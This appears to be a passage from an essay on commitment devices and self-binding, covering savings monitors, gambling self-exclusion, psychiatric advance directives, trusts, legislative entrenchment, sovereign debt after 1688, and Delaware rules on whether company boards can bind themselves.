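In an experiment reported in *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019) helped about 1,300 people in 60 Indian villages set a six-month savings goal and open an ordinary account, from which they could withdraw money whenever they liked. Some savers also got a monitor, another villager who learned every two weeks how much the saver had put away. The monitor had no power to stop a withdrawal and could only think less of the saver and tell other people about it.

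In the 30 villages where Breza and Chandrasekhar assigned monitors at random, savers with a monitor saved 36% more across all their accounts than savers without one. Monitors who had more connections in the village had a larger effect, as did those socially closer to the saver. About 63% of monitors talked to others about the saver's progress. Fifteen months after the experiment ended, savers still had the extra savings, and other villagers had changed their opinions of how responsible the savers were.

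These savers controlled their money but not the information about it. The researchers' staff read each passbook and took the figures to the monitor, so a saver who emptied her account couldn't hide the withdrawal or dismiss the monitor. Lohmann's audience cost, which discourages politicians from firing central bankers, works the same way among neighbours. The effect probably depends on the neighbours mattering a good deal to the saver. Breza and Chandrasekhar doubt that monitors would be as effective in cities, where people can often turn to someone outside their own network.

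The monitors also earned a small bonus of 50 rupees if the saver got halfway to her goal and another 150 if she reached it. A monitor might therefore help a saver appear to succeed, for example by lending her the last few rupees. To test for this, Breza and Chandrasekhar checked whether monitored savers often finished just above the halfway mark. Monitored savers did so less often than savers without monitors, whose success earned nobody a bonus.

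In the other 30 villages, savers chose their own monitors. They saved about as much as people with assigned monitors, even though they could have picked lenient friends. However, people without monitors in the same villages saved just as much, so it is unclear whether the chosen monitors raised total savings. Breza and Chandrasekhar suspect that letting people choose started more conversations about saving, which people without monitors overheard. Savers with chosen monitors were still about 6 percentage points more likely to reach their goals than their unmonitored neighbours.

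*Appointments* (2021), a study of HIV testing among men in Malawi, also found that a loose arrangement could work well. For men who wanted a commitment device, an appointment they could skip without paying anything worked almost as well as an appointment with their own money at stake, and much better than staking money without an appointment. The study's explanation is that people care how they look to others, and failing to show up makes them look bad.

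Another experiment, Karlan and Linden's *Loose Knots* (2014), compared strict and loose commitments. Schoolchildren in Uganda saved for school supplies, and at the end of term some schools paid out the savings as vouchers for supplies while others paid in cash. The children saved more when they were paid in cash. A strict commitment can discourage people from putting money into it, and then it restricts little of their spending.

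### Setting your own penalty

People who design their own commitments may make them too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered half of a sample of 913 low-income people in the Philippines an account with regular deposits. Each client chose the penalty for default, which went to charity. The bank closed the account and charged the penalty if the client fell three deposits behind (Hofmann, *When Commitment Fails*, a summary John wrote under an earlier name).

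About 27% of these people opened an account, and 55% of those who did defaulted, losing 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. The offer still raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, nearly three times as much as a copy of SEED that John offered to another group. Clients mostly either completed the plan or stopped right after the opening deposit. If the defaulters had just been unlucky, more would have stopped partway through.

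John's preferred explanation is that they set their penalties too low. Like the bond on the faulty product, a penalty has to hurt more than keeping the promise. Suppose a saver expects making her deposits to feel like a loss of 6, so she sets a penalty of 8, thinking it is enough. When the deposits fall due, they feel like a loss of 10, so she pays the 8 instead and ends up with a fine and no savings. Had she predicted this, she would have set a penalty of 12 or not signed up. In John's data, people who seemed more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up. Those of them who did sign up chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

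John also compared earlier studies and found that often fewer than half of those who take on a commitment follow through. In one study of commercial weight-loss bets, only 20% won.

Not everyone who signs a commitment contract is trying to control themselves. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. About half of those who agreed to go more also agreed to go less. When the researchers made people more aware of their time inconsistency, fewer of them wanted a contract, although the usual theory predicts that more would. Some people probably sign because they misunderstand the offer or find it awkward to refuse. So the fact that someone signed voluntarily doesn't show that they expect to keep the promise, or that they have thought about whether they could.

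### Choosing your own referee

Karlan, who worked on both Green Bank experiments, also helped to start stickK, a website where users set goals and can stake money on them and name a referee to check their reports. On the site, one of the founders describes an earlier weight-loss contract with a friend from graduate school. The friend's weight went up, and he had to pay the founder $15,000. The founder took the money because otherwise "no future contracts would ever work". The two eventually agreed to end the contract, and the founder gained 15 pounds in the next five months.

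Each friend had a reason to be strict, because he wanted the other to be strict with him. This relational contract held even when $15,000 was due. But nobody else had a say in it, so the friends could release each other as soon as both wanted to stop.

Most stickK users don't go this far. *Sticky Goals* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analysed 75,828 goals and found that users were their own referees in 81% of them. Even when users had money at stake, they judged themselves about two thirds of the time. Goals with a friend as referee had higher reported success rates, by about 4 percentage points for goals with weekly reports and 65 points for goals with a single deadline, after adjusting for other features of the contract. *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Jangra, Shah and Kumaraguru) analysed 397,456 contracts from 2023 or earlier and also found more success among those with an outside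 referee.

None of this is good evidence that referees work. Users who ask a friend to check on them are probably more determined from the start, and "success" means only that somebody reported it. stickK acknowledges in *How it Works* that people who report on themselves are tempted to claim success. A friend may not be much stricter, since he has a friendship to protect. A better test would randomly assign users to judge themselves, choose a friend as referee or accept a stranger, but nobody seems to have run it. The Indian villages are the closest substitute, and the researchers there checked the passbooks themselves.

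The stickK data are more informative about how people avoid admitting failure. According to Jangra and colleagues, users had lost about $1.5 million by reporting that they had failed and $4.2 million by not reporting at all, which stickK counts as failure. Some of those who didn't report had probably just lost interest. But if stickK had let users keep their stakes unless someone reported a failure, they would have kept nearly three quarters of what they lost.

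### Asking doctors to ignore you

People with bipolar disorder may know that in a manic episode they will feel wonderful, spend their savings and refuse treatment. Some want to write a self-binding directive, a document asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they object at the time. In England, a patient can make a binding refusal of future treatment but not a binding request for it.

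The Netherlands gives these directives legal force. Under its law on compulsory mental health care, which took effect in January 2020, a patient aged 16 or over can draw one up with the clinician responsible for their care. It describes when treatment should start, what it may involve and how long it may last. The patient must be able to judge their own interests when they write it, and a court still has to authorize the compulsory treatment. A patient who is well can withdraw the directive, but an objection during the episode doesn't cancel it. In answer to Pelc's question about which Ulysses the crew should trust, Dutch law lets patients release their helpers except while they are too ill to use that power properly.

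In a UK online survey analysed by Gergel and colleagues (2021), 82% of 565 people who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder favoured self-binding directives. Most of these supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking. The 12% who were opposed mentioned practical difficulties and human rights, and some said that their thinking when ill was also valid. The respondents were volunteers judging a proposal, so the survey measured what they wanted rather than how well directives work.

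The main objection is that the patient may be less confused than the directive assumes. Someone in the early stages of mania may still understand the treatment and have reasons for refusing it. If doctors wait until she can no longer decide, she may already have done the damage she wanted to prevent, but if they act earlier, they override a competent adult because of something she wrote months ago. Parfit's middle-aged Russian, who wasn't ill, could make the same complaint.

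In 2014, the United Nations committee on the rights of people with disabilities supported advance planning, but said that a directive should take effect at a point the person has chosen, not when someone else decides that she lacks mental capacity. It also opposed forced treatment. A defender of self-binding directives can reply that the patient herself chose when the directive would take effect and agreed to be treated by force. But she may have written it with a clinician she depends on and found it hard to say no.

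The doctors may also do too little. A hospital may be short of beds, and a doctor may dislike forcing treatment on someone who is pleading to go home. During the episode the patient won't complain if the doctors leave her alone. Still, the episode will probably end, and the doctors will then have to explain themselves to the person who gave the first instruction, like the helpers of Schelling's drinker.

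### Asking a casino to turn you away

A gambler who signs up for self-exclusion asks a casino or betting company to turn him away for a set period. When the urge returns, he wants to get in, and the company, unlike the bank in the smoking experiment, stands to make money by letting him. It doesn't even need to renegotiate the agreement. It only has to fail to recognize him.

Since the 1990s, Missouri has kept a statewide list of people who have banned themselves from its casinos. Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 of them four to ten years after they joined. Most were gambling less and had fewer problems, but half of those who had tried to re-enter a Missouri casino had succeeded several times. Nelson and colleagues suggested that people may benefit more from signing up than from enforcement. This is plausible, but people usually join such a list when their gambling is at its worst,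 and many would have cut down anyway.

Online companies can block an account more reliably than a doorman can remember a face, but they must be willing to do it. In 2017 Britain's Gambling Commission announced a £7.8 million penalty package for the betting firm 888. A technical fault had let more than 7,000 self-excluded customers keep using its bingo site, where they deposited £3.5 million over 13 months. The fault may have been an honest mistake, but 888 would probably have found it sooner if it had been costing the company that much.

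The customer may not be able to recover his losses either. In 2006 Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill to stop taking his bets. Its staff kept taking them, and he lost about £2 million. The English courts accepted that the company had let him down but rejected his claim in 2008, because they thought he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway.

The Indian savers could take their money out at any time, but they did well because someone with no reason to want them to fail would hear about any withdrawal. A gambler who slips back into a casino has no one like that watching. An easy way out does the most harm when the helper wants the person to use it, so in that case it is safer to let someone else decide whether to release them.

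Britain has moved in that direction. Since 2020 the Gambling Commission has required every online company it licenses to use GAMSTOP, a single national register. A gambler signs up for a minimum term of six months, one year or five years, and can't cancel before it ends. Companies still have to turn him away, but they no longer control the list, and they risk their licences if they ignore it. The register doesn't cover unlicensed foreign sites, some of which advertise themselves as "not on GAMSTOP" to attract the people who are on it.

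## Which legal devices take away the power to change one's mind?

A gambler who joins GAMSTOP can't cancel early, and the Gambling Commission can punish a company that lets him bet anyway. With many other legal devices for self-restraint, either the person who made the commitment can cancel it, or nobody who would object to a breach has the right to sue.

### Contracts and agents

A contract needs at least two parties. The landowner whose neighbours worry about her dogs can't make a contract with herself to keep them chained, because she would be the only person who could sue, and Hobbes's objection would apply. She could sign a contract with her watchman that requires him to keep the dogs chained whatever she tells him later. But they can end that contract whenever they both agree to, and she can pay him to agree.

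A clause forbidding any change to a contract doesn't stop the parties from changing it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo pointed out in New York in 1919 that people who make a contract can unmake it, and that they can drop a clause against changes like any other. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2018 that a clause against spoken changes is binding, but the parties can still cancel the whole contract in writing.

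The neighbours are safer if the landowner makes the promise to them. They can then sue her if the dogs get loose, and only they can release her. A watchman's contract that gives them a right to enforce it may also be enough. Under an English law of 1999, the landowner and the watchman generally can't cancel such a right once they know the neighbours have relied on it, unless the contract reserves the power to do so. Many commercial contracts contain a clause that denies outsiders any right to enforce them, so anyone hoping to rely on somebody else's contract should check for one first.

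An agent's authority is usually even easier to cancel. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall explained that one person's power to act for another "depends on the will and license of that other", so it normally ends when the person who granted it withdraws it. If Parfit's young Russian had only authorized a friend to give his land to the peasants, his older self could have withdrawn that authority the day before the transfer.

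Marshall allowed an exception for an agent whose power protects the agent's own interest. Rousmanier had borrowed money from Hunt and, as security, gave him a power of attorney to sell two ships, the *Nereus* and the *Industry*. Marshall held that Rousmanier couldn't have revoked this power while he was alive, because he had given it in return for the loan. But Rousmanier died before repaying, and the power ended at his death because Hunt had to sign any sale in Rousmanier's name, and a sale can't be made in the name of someone who has died. The power would have survived only if Hunt had held an interest in the ships themselves, as he would have with a mortgage. Rousmanier had offered him a mortgage, but their lawyer had recommended the power of attorney.

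A lender like Hunt can be relied on to protect his own security, since he loses money if he gives it up. A safety officer whose authority protects the public is in a weaker position. Her employer can withdraw that authority, and if this breaches her contract, a court will usually award her money rather than restore her powers.

### Whose money is in the trust?

In a trust, a person called the settlor hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for the beneficiaries and can be sued by them if he doesn't. In England the settlor can't take the property back unless she reserved the right to do so. In most American states she can now revoke the trust unless its terms say otherwise.

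Nobody can be both the only trustee and the only beneficiary of a trust, because the only person who could sue the trustee would be the trustee. The trustee's ownership and the beneficiary's interest combine into ordinary ownership, which lawyers call merger. Adding a second beneficiary avoids the problem, even if that person will receive only what is left when the first one dies.

A separate trustee doesn't always help either. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a will left East India Company stock on trust for a child, and the trustees were to save the income and hand everything over when he turned 25. At 21, then the age of majority, he asked for all of it, and the court held that he didn't have to wait. Wilde (2023) explains in *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* that lawyers now take the case to stand for a wider rule, under which the beneficiaries can end a trust whatever the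 settlor wanted if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to everything in it, and agree.

Judges usually explain this by saying that the property already belonged to the beneficiary. Lord Langdale, who decided the case, later added that the young man could sell his right to the stock anyway, so making him wait would only have benefited the buyer. If the stock was worth £10,000 and a buyer wanted a return of 10% a year, the right to receive it in four years would have sold for about £6,830.

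A settlor can't exclude the rule by writing that it doesn't apply, but Wilde notes that a settlor can draft the trust to avoid it. For example, she can leave the stock to a hospital if the young man dies before he is 25. Under those terms he isn't entitled to everything, so he can't end the trust without the hospital's agreement.

Suppose the firm with the faulty product puts its bond of 12 in a trust that will return it in five years whatever happens. The firm is the only beneficiary, so it can demand the money at once. If the trustee must instead pay the buyers whenever the firm leaves a faulty product on sale, the firm needs the consent of every buyer, including those it hasn't met yet, to get the money back early. Betting with many people, as Schelling suggested, works for the same reason. In England a court can consent on behalf of children and people nobody can yet identify, but it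 has to consider whether the change is good for them.

American courts ruled differently. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a father had left part of his estate in trust for his son Adelbert, to be paid as $10,000 at 21, $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. After receiving the first payment, Adelbert sued for the remainder. The court agreed that the money was his alone but refused to order early payment. It reasoned that his father had been free to attach conditions to his own property, and that these conditions served a purpose because Adelbert was less likely to spend money the trustees still held. He could still sell his right to the later payments, and his creditors could take it.

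Under the *Claflin* rule, which most American states follow, the beneficiaries can't end a trust by themselves if an important purpose of the settlor remains unfulfilled. The court applied the rule in *Young v. Snow* (1897) even though the trustee had half agreed to end the trust. But a trustee who pays early may face no consequences. In a similar case in 1913, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that if the trustees had ignored the dates in the will and paid the legatees as they came of age, nobody could have called them to account. Only the beneficiaries could have sued, and they would already have had their money. So the rule lets a trustee refuse the beneficiaries' demands, but it does little to stop a trustee from giving in to them.

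The rule also does little for people who want to bind themselves. A settlor who is still alive can usually end the trust if all the beneficiaries agree, and a settlor who is the only beneficiary needs nobody else's consent. A *Claflin* trust could therefore have controlled Ulysses's spending only if someone else, such as his father, had set it up.

### Putting money out of one's own reach

For a long time, people couldn't shelter their money from creditors by putting it in a trust for themselves, because creditors could claim whatever the trustee was allowed to pay the settlor. The Cook Islands changed this in the 1980s, Alaska and Delaware followed in 1997, and about 20 American states now allow self-settled asset-protection trusts. The settlor gives money to a trustee who may pay her but doesn't have to, and after a few years most of her creditors can't reach the money. She can then tell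 a creditor that she has no power to pay him.

Whether a judge believes someone who says she can't get money back from her trust depends on who controls the trustee. In 1998 a federal court ordered Denyse and Michael Anderson, whom the Federal Trade Commission had sued over an investment scheme, to bring back money from their trust in the Cook Islands. The trust's terms treated such an order as an "event of duress", which removed the Andersons as trustees and left a local company as the only trustee. They asked the company for the money, and it refused. The judge jailed them for contempt, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 1999.

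The Andersons had also made themselves the trust's protectors. A protector watches over a trustee and may have the power to replace it, veto its payments or change the terms. As protectors, the Andersons had a say in whether an event of duress had occurred, which gave them the power to change the trustee's refusal. The appeals court therefore did not accept that they had lost control.

An independent protector can make a trust stronger by dismissing a trustee who gives in to the settlor. But the settlor may also have chosen the protector, and the law on protectors' duties varies by jurisdiction. If the trust's terms free the protector from any duty to the beneficiaries, nobody can sue him for failing to act.

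### Trusts for a purpose

A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. This avoids the problem in *Saunders v Vautier*, because nobody can agree to end the trust and divide the money. But it also means the trust lacks the people who would normally sue the trustee, and for this reason English judges have refused to recognize most such trusts since 1804, when a court struck down a gift for whatever "benevolent" objects the Bishop of Durham might choose. Charities are the main exception, because the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf.

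The courts also made a few exceptions for animals and graves. Suppose a man leaves £20,000 for the care of his cat, with whatever remains at its death going to his niece. The cat can't sue the trustee, but the niece can because she has an interest in the money. She will get every pound the trustee doesn't spend on the cat, so she will probably complain if he spends too much on it and has much less reason to complain if he forgets to feed it.

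Modern laws try to solve this by giving someone the job of enforcing the trust. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, lets the settlor name an enforcer and lets a court appoint one if she doesn't. It limits most non-charitable purpose trusts to 21 years, though some states, including Delaware, have dropped the limit. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing the company's directors, as a purpose trust under Delaware law. Under a 1997 Cayman Islands law, only enforcers appointed by the trust's terms or a court can sue, even if the trust has beneficiaries.

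The enforcer of a purpose trust is another guarantor, so the same questions apply to him. A settlor who can replace him can stop a lawsuit by doing so. But if he loses interest and nobody can replace him, nobody will sue. A purpose trust can therefore easily go unenforced, even though it is hard to cancel.

### Can one legislature bind the next?

A settlor can bind her heirs because a court has authority over all of them. It is harder for a parliament to bind its successors, since they will have the same power to make law. The traditional rule in Britain and America is that no legislature can bind the next, and that if two laws conflict, the later one applies.

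In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined the rule that Parliament can't bind its successors. He compared it with the old puzzle of whether an all-powerful God could limit his own power. A parliament with what Hart called continuing omnipotence can make or repeal any law at any time but can't limit what later parliaments do, while one with self-embracing omnipotence can also give up some of its power for good. Hart saw nothing contradictory in either idea. Which kind of power a parliament has depends on what judges and other officials accept, and British officials had long accepted the continuing kind.

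So Hobbes described only one possible kind of sovereign. But an outsider can't tell from a promise that says "for ever" which kind he is dealing with. In the 1840s Ohio "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of its county, on condition that local people provided land and money for public buildings. About 30 years later the state moved the seat to Youngstown, and the Supreme Court allowed it.

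A milder approach is to let later legislatures repeal a law but control how they do it. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales made it unlawful to abolish its upper house without a referendum, or to repeal that requirement without one. After an election, a new majority tried to do both without asking the voters. The courts stopped it, and the final court of appeal in London agreed in 1932. The protection held because a higher legislature, the British Parliament, had passed a law in 1865 requiring colonial parliaments to follow whatever procedure existing law set for such changes.

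The British Parliament has no higher legislature. A 2011 law required the votes of two thirds of all members of the House of Commons for an early election. In October 2019 the government asked for one and fell well short of two thirds. The next day the Commons passed a short government bill that set an election date regardless of the 2011 law. The vote was 438 to 20, but a simple majority would have been enough.

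Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued in *Legislative Entrenchment* that American legislatures should be allowed to bind their successors. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to repeal than it was to adopt. Their example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. A later majority could first repeal the two-thirds rule and then lift the ban, so repealing that rule must also require a two-thirds majority. The majority might still order the police to ignore cyclists, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". Posner and Vermeule reply that courts already have to recognize such tricks when people try to avoid taxes or get around a constitution.

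They also think that critics exaggerate how unusual entrenchment is. Suppose the legislature, instead of banning bicycles, covers the park's smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wants bicycles there must pay for new paths. If one legislature may burden the next with gravel, they ask, why can't it do so with a voting rule? Laws that expire on a set date also control what happens during a later legislature's term, and nobody objects to them.

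Posner and Vermeule think entrenchment can also be useful. A lender might charge a government less interest if a future government needed a supermajority to default. Dicey, the Victorian jurist usually cited for the traditional rule, had to explain away the Acts that united England with Scotland and Ireland, which were declared permanent. He pointed out that later parliaments had violated them. Posner and Vermeule answer that the protections had lasted longer than many constitutions before they were violated.

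*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) replied in defence of the traditional rule. One common objection is that the gravel and the voting rule are not alike. Any majority can decide that new paths are worth the money, but a two-thirds rule in a chamber of 100 lets 34 members block the other 66. A party with 51 seats that expects to lose the next election could protect its whole programme this way. Levinson and Sachs (2015) question whether to forbid only this open kind of entrenchment, since parties can get similar results by redrawing electoral districts, admitting friendly new states or moving decisions to an agency. That is a good reason to worry about those methods too, but it does little to justify allowing open entrenchment as well.

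Posner and Vermeule say that an entrenched law would bind later legislatures, but they take no position on whether courts should enforce it. That may be the most important part of the essay for people who rely on such a law, because if courts don't enforce it, the majority that wants to break it will also decide whether it applies.

American law does contain a weaker version. The National Emergencies Act says that a later law overrides it only if that law mentions the Act and states that it is overriding it. A simple majority is still enough, but it has to act openly. The Act thus legally requires the kind of publicity that Lohmann thought discouraged governments from breaking their word.

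### When the state must pay for breaking its word

A government can also sign a contract that it would have to pay to break. In the 1980s hundreds of American savings banks, known as thrifts, were failing, and the federal agency that insured their deposits didn't have enough money to close them all. Regulators therefore encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones. If a failing thrift owed its depositors 100 and had assets worth only 90, regulators allowed the buyer to record the missing 10 as an asset called goodwill, and to count it for many years towards the capital that every thrift had to hold.

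In 1989 Congress passed a law that stopped thrifts from counting this goodwill. Some buyers raised new capital, but many failed, according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*. Three of the buyers sued. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp. et al* (1996), seven of the nine justices held the government liable, though they gave their reasons in three opinions. Congress was free to change the law, and regulators could no longer honour the agreements. But the contracts put the risk of such a change on the government, so it had to pay damages.

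The Justice Department (1998) reported that many similar cases followed. The courts took years to decide what each thrift had lost. Glendale Federal, one of the original three, won $909 million in 1999, but the government appealed. The final award, about $381 million, came in 2004, 15 years after Congress broke the agreement.

Damages work like the cost of override in Lohmann's model, except that they rise with the harm. A government that must compensate its victims will therefore break its promise only if it gains more than they lose. This can be sensible, since some promises turn out to be foolish. But the government counts only the losses of people who can sue. If a thrift failed, its shareholders might eventually benefit from a judgment, but its employees and the shops that depended on them had no contract with the government.

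Posner and Vermeule argue against their critics that if one Congress can make the next pay for breaking a government contract, it is hard to see why it can't also require the next to find a supermajority to repeal a law. But a simple majority can always choose to pay damages, so the later Congress can still change its mind as long as it pays.

### The debts of the English Crown

*Winstar* depended on the government obeying its own courts. Lenders to the English Crown in the early seventeenth century couldn't count on that. In 1617 King James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8% on its own authority, and repaid the money only in 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million of debt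 in what is known as the Stop of the Exchequer.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 solved this problem. Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II. The Crown then needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans, and could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against it. From 1694 it borrowed largely through the new Bank of England, which could not lend to it without Parliament's permission. North and Weingast concluded that the Crown became credible because its lenders now had representatives who could stop it from breaking its promises.

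They also asked why Parliament didn't start breaking promises itself. Doing so needed the agreement of the Crown and both houses, and the courts might block it. The Whigs, who dominated Parliament for much of the period, drew support from merchants and investors who wanted the government to leave their property alone. Parliament could still repeal any law, but getting the Crown and both houses to agree to a repeal had become difficult.

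Their evidence comes from the loans themselves.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on a new long-term loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1 million | None made |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 14% (1693) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |

Lenders normally want a higher interest rate when a borrower asks for far more money. The government's debt rose more than fiftyfold in about 30 years while its interest rate fell, so North and Weingast concluded that lenders must have come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

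Several economic historians doubt that the Revolution caused the fall in rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also didn't borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman's *Financial Developments in London* cites Clark's (1996) finding that the Revolution had no significant effect on the return to capital in general. London's rates were already falling. Sussman calculated from the city government's accounts, in an earlier version of the same work titled *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited*, that the city's borrowing costs fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, mostly in step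 with Amsterdam's.

These findings count strongly against using the 3% interest rate of the 1730s as proof of what happened in 1688. They count less against using the rise in borrowing, because lenders may respond to an unreliable borrower by lending less instead of charging more. Suppose a default would cost the Crown £1.1 million in lost trade, taxes and goodwill, so that it will repay any debt up to that amount. At 10% interest, lenders can safely lend £1 million. If they charge 20%, the Crown will owe more for every pound it borrows, so they can safely lend only about £917,000. Now suppose a reform makes the Crown's promise ten times stronger by raising the cost of default to £11 million. Lenders can then safely lend £10 million, still at 10%.

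Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, relies on an argument of this kind. Nobody voluntarily made long-term loans to the Crown before 1693, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the 14%. Long-term debt then grew from nothing to £29.6 million by 1715. Cox can compare short-term rates, which fell from about 10% in the early 1690s to between 7% and 9% later in the decade. William's expensive war with France explains why he wanted so much money, but not why people were willing to lend it to him.

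Cox disagrees with North and Weingast about how the reform worked, stressing that Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life, but William got the customs duties for six months, then another six, then a year. To measure the effect, Cox discounts each grant, at 10% a year, for the time Parliament would have to wait to end it. On this measure, Parliament could threaten about 7% of James's income and 69% of William's. The king couldn't ignore Parliament for long, much as a guarantor with a short term can't ignore whoever reappoints it.

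Cox also thinks that Parliament gained a veto over new borrowing but not over default. Each loan had its own tax to pay the interest, and these taxes often brought in too little. Paying the lenders in full then required a new law, and either the king or Parliament could cause a partial default by refusing to agree to one. A veto protects a promise that will be kept unless somebody acts, such as a ban on selling a piece of land, but not one that somebody must act to keep. For example, a safety committee with a veto over new products can stop a launch but can't make the company pay for tests.

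Lenders therefore depended on having allies in power. According to *What we can learn from the early history of sovereign debt* (2015), some scholars think that European states gained access to credit when their institutions favoured a merchant oligarchy. This resembles Posen's view that independent central banks survive where bankers defend them. It also suggests that the settlement protected the Crown's new creditors better than it protected people with less influence.

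The holders of the debts from 1672 were in a weaker position. Charles II had promised them 6% a year on the money he hadn't repaid, but the payments stopped in the 1680s. After the Revolution they sued, and in 1700 the House of Lords, the highest court in the country, ruled in their favour. Parliament then passed a law that cut their interest to 3% and let the government clear the debt by repaying half the principal.

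## Can a company's board tie its own hands when shareholders elect it?

Parliament could cut the interest it owed because no court could overrule it. A company's board has less freedom, since shareholders can vote it out and judges can set aside its promises. Much of the law on this comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's company law, the board of directors runs the company or supervises the people who do. The shareholders elect the directors, usually once a year, but can't give the board orders about the business. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally dismiss a director without giving a reason. If a board promises the public that the company will withdraw faulty products, the board is the guarantor, the shareholders are the controller and the buyers are the audience.

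Directors also have a legal duty to act carefully and loyally for the company and its shareholders, so they have to use their own judgement in each decision. Courts object when a board promises to give up that judgement, but directors can still sign ordinary contracts. If one board takes a ten-year lease on a factory, the next board must pay the rent or damages, as the American government had to pay the thrifts.

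### Binding the next board

In August 1998 Mentor Graphics offered $12.125 a share for Quickturn Design Systems, which made equipment for testing chip designs. Quickturn's shares had been trading at about $8, but its board refused. The company had a poison pill, a plan that makes buying a large stake without the board's approval ruinously expensive.

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and a bidder buys 20 of them. The pill lets everyone else buy one new share at $5 for each share they own. If they all do, the company is worth $1,400 and has 180 shares, so each is worth about $7.78. The bidder's stake falls from $200 to about $156.

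No bidder wants to trigger this, so a hostile bidder usually asks the shareholders to elect new directors who will cancel the pill. When Mentor tried this, Quickturn's board changed the pill so that new directors would have to wait six months before they could cancel it in favour of a bidder who had backed their election.

The Delaware Supreme Court struck down this change in *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998). It held that a company can limit its board's basic authority only in its charter, and Quickturn's charter contained no such limit. The six-month delay would have kept new directors from using their judgement about selling the company, one of the most important decisions a board makes. New directors could choose to wait six months without this rule, which the old board had defended as giving them time to learn about the business.

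A board can't make its safety policy permanent by resolving that later boards may not change it. Under the traditional rule, a parliament can't bind its successors either, but a company has a charter that ranks above its board.

### A merger that nobody could stop

*Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003) concerned a promise to one outsider. NCS, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had defaulted on about $350 million of debt. Omnicare had offered to buy its assets out of bankruptcy, which would have left the shareholders with nothing. Genesis offered a merger that would pay them something, but it had lost an earlier bidding contest to Omnicare and wanted to be sure this deal would go through.

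Omnicare made a better but conditional offer just before NCS signed its merger agreement with Genesis in July 2002. The NCS board used that offer to get more money from Genesis, and in return it gave Genesis the certainty it wanted that the merger would go through. The agreement required NCS to hold a shareholder vote on the merger even if the board stopped recommending it. It also had no fiduciary out, a clause that lets a board abandon a deal when its duties to shareholders require it. Two directors who together held a majority of the votes signed separate agreements to vote for the merger.

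Omnicare then made a firm offer worth more than twice as much. The Delaware Supreme Court voted three to two not to enforce the Genesis deal. The majority said the board's duties continued after signing, so the board needed a way out of the deal. The dissenters replied that the directors had taken the best firm offer available when they signed. Genesis might not have bid without the locks, and Omnicare might never have improved its offer without Genesis's bid.

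Omnicare eventually paid $5.50 a share, so the ruling made NCS's shareholders much better off. But a company in the same trouble today can't give a cautious bidder the assurance that Genesis wanted, and it may get no bid at all. This is another case of time inconsistency, because shareholders want their board to be able to make a binding promise but no longer want it bound once someone offers them more.

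Lawyers soon found a way round the ruling. If a few shareholders hold most of the votes, they can approve a merger in writing shortly after the board signs it. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes first, accepted such a deal in 2011. The board can arrange for shareholders to approve the deal before anyone makes a better offer, so it doesn't have to promise that they will still want it in two months.

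### A founder's veto

When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed a contract requiring the board to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of decision, which covered nearly everything important. The contract added little to his power at first, because he held 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). Such a contract matters more once a founder has sold most of his shares.

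A pension fund that had bought shares in 2014 sued in 2023. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery ruled that much of the contract was void because it took away authority that section 141(a) gives to the board. Many companies had similar contracts, and the Delaware legislature acted within months. Under the new section 122(18), a company can promise current or future shareholders that it won't take certain actions without their approval. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* explains that the contract can include only terms that the charter could lawfully contain. The change didn't affect lawsuits already pending.

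On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling without deciding whether the contract had violated section 141(a). As Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, the court reasoned that Moelis could have put the same terms in its charter, so the contract was voidable rather than void. A void contract never takes effect, however late the challenge, but a voidable one stands unless someone challenges it in time, and the pension fund had waited nine years. In May 2026, in *Wagner v. BRP Group*, the court acknowledged that its January ruling had changed the law.

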